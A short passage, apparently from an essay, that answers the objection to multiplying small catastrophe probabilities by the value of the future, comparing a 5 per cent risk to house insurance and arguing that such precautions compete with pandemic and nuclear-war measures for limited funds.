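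The objection holds against anyone who bases a small probability only on other people's alarm and then multiplies it by the value of the whole future. It is weaker when the probability is 5 per cent than when it is one in a billion, and people routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 5 per cent in any year. A precaution that passes the threshold should still not be funded automatically, since measures against pandemics and nuclear war may pass it as well. A government that cannot afford them all has to compare how much risk each would remove for the same sum.
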